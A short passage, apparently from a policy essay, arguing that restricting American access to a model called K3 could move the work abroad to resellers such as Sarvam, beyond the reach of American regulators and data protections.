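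The work could also move abroad. The signatories of the July letter warned that premature restrictions would "drive innovation overseas". They have an interest in saying so, but a foreign market for these models already exists. Constantin reports that Sarvam, an Indian AI company, has started selling access to Chinese models. An American customer who could no longer get K3 from an American cloud might get it from a company like Sarvam, where the customer's data would be less protected and no American regulator could ask who else was using the model.
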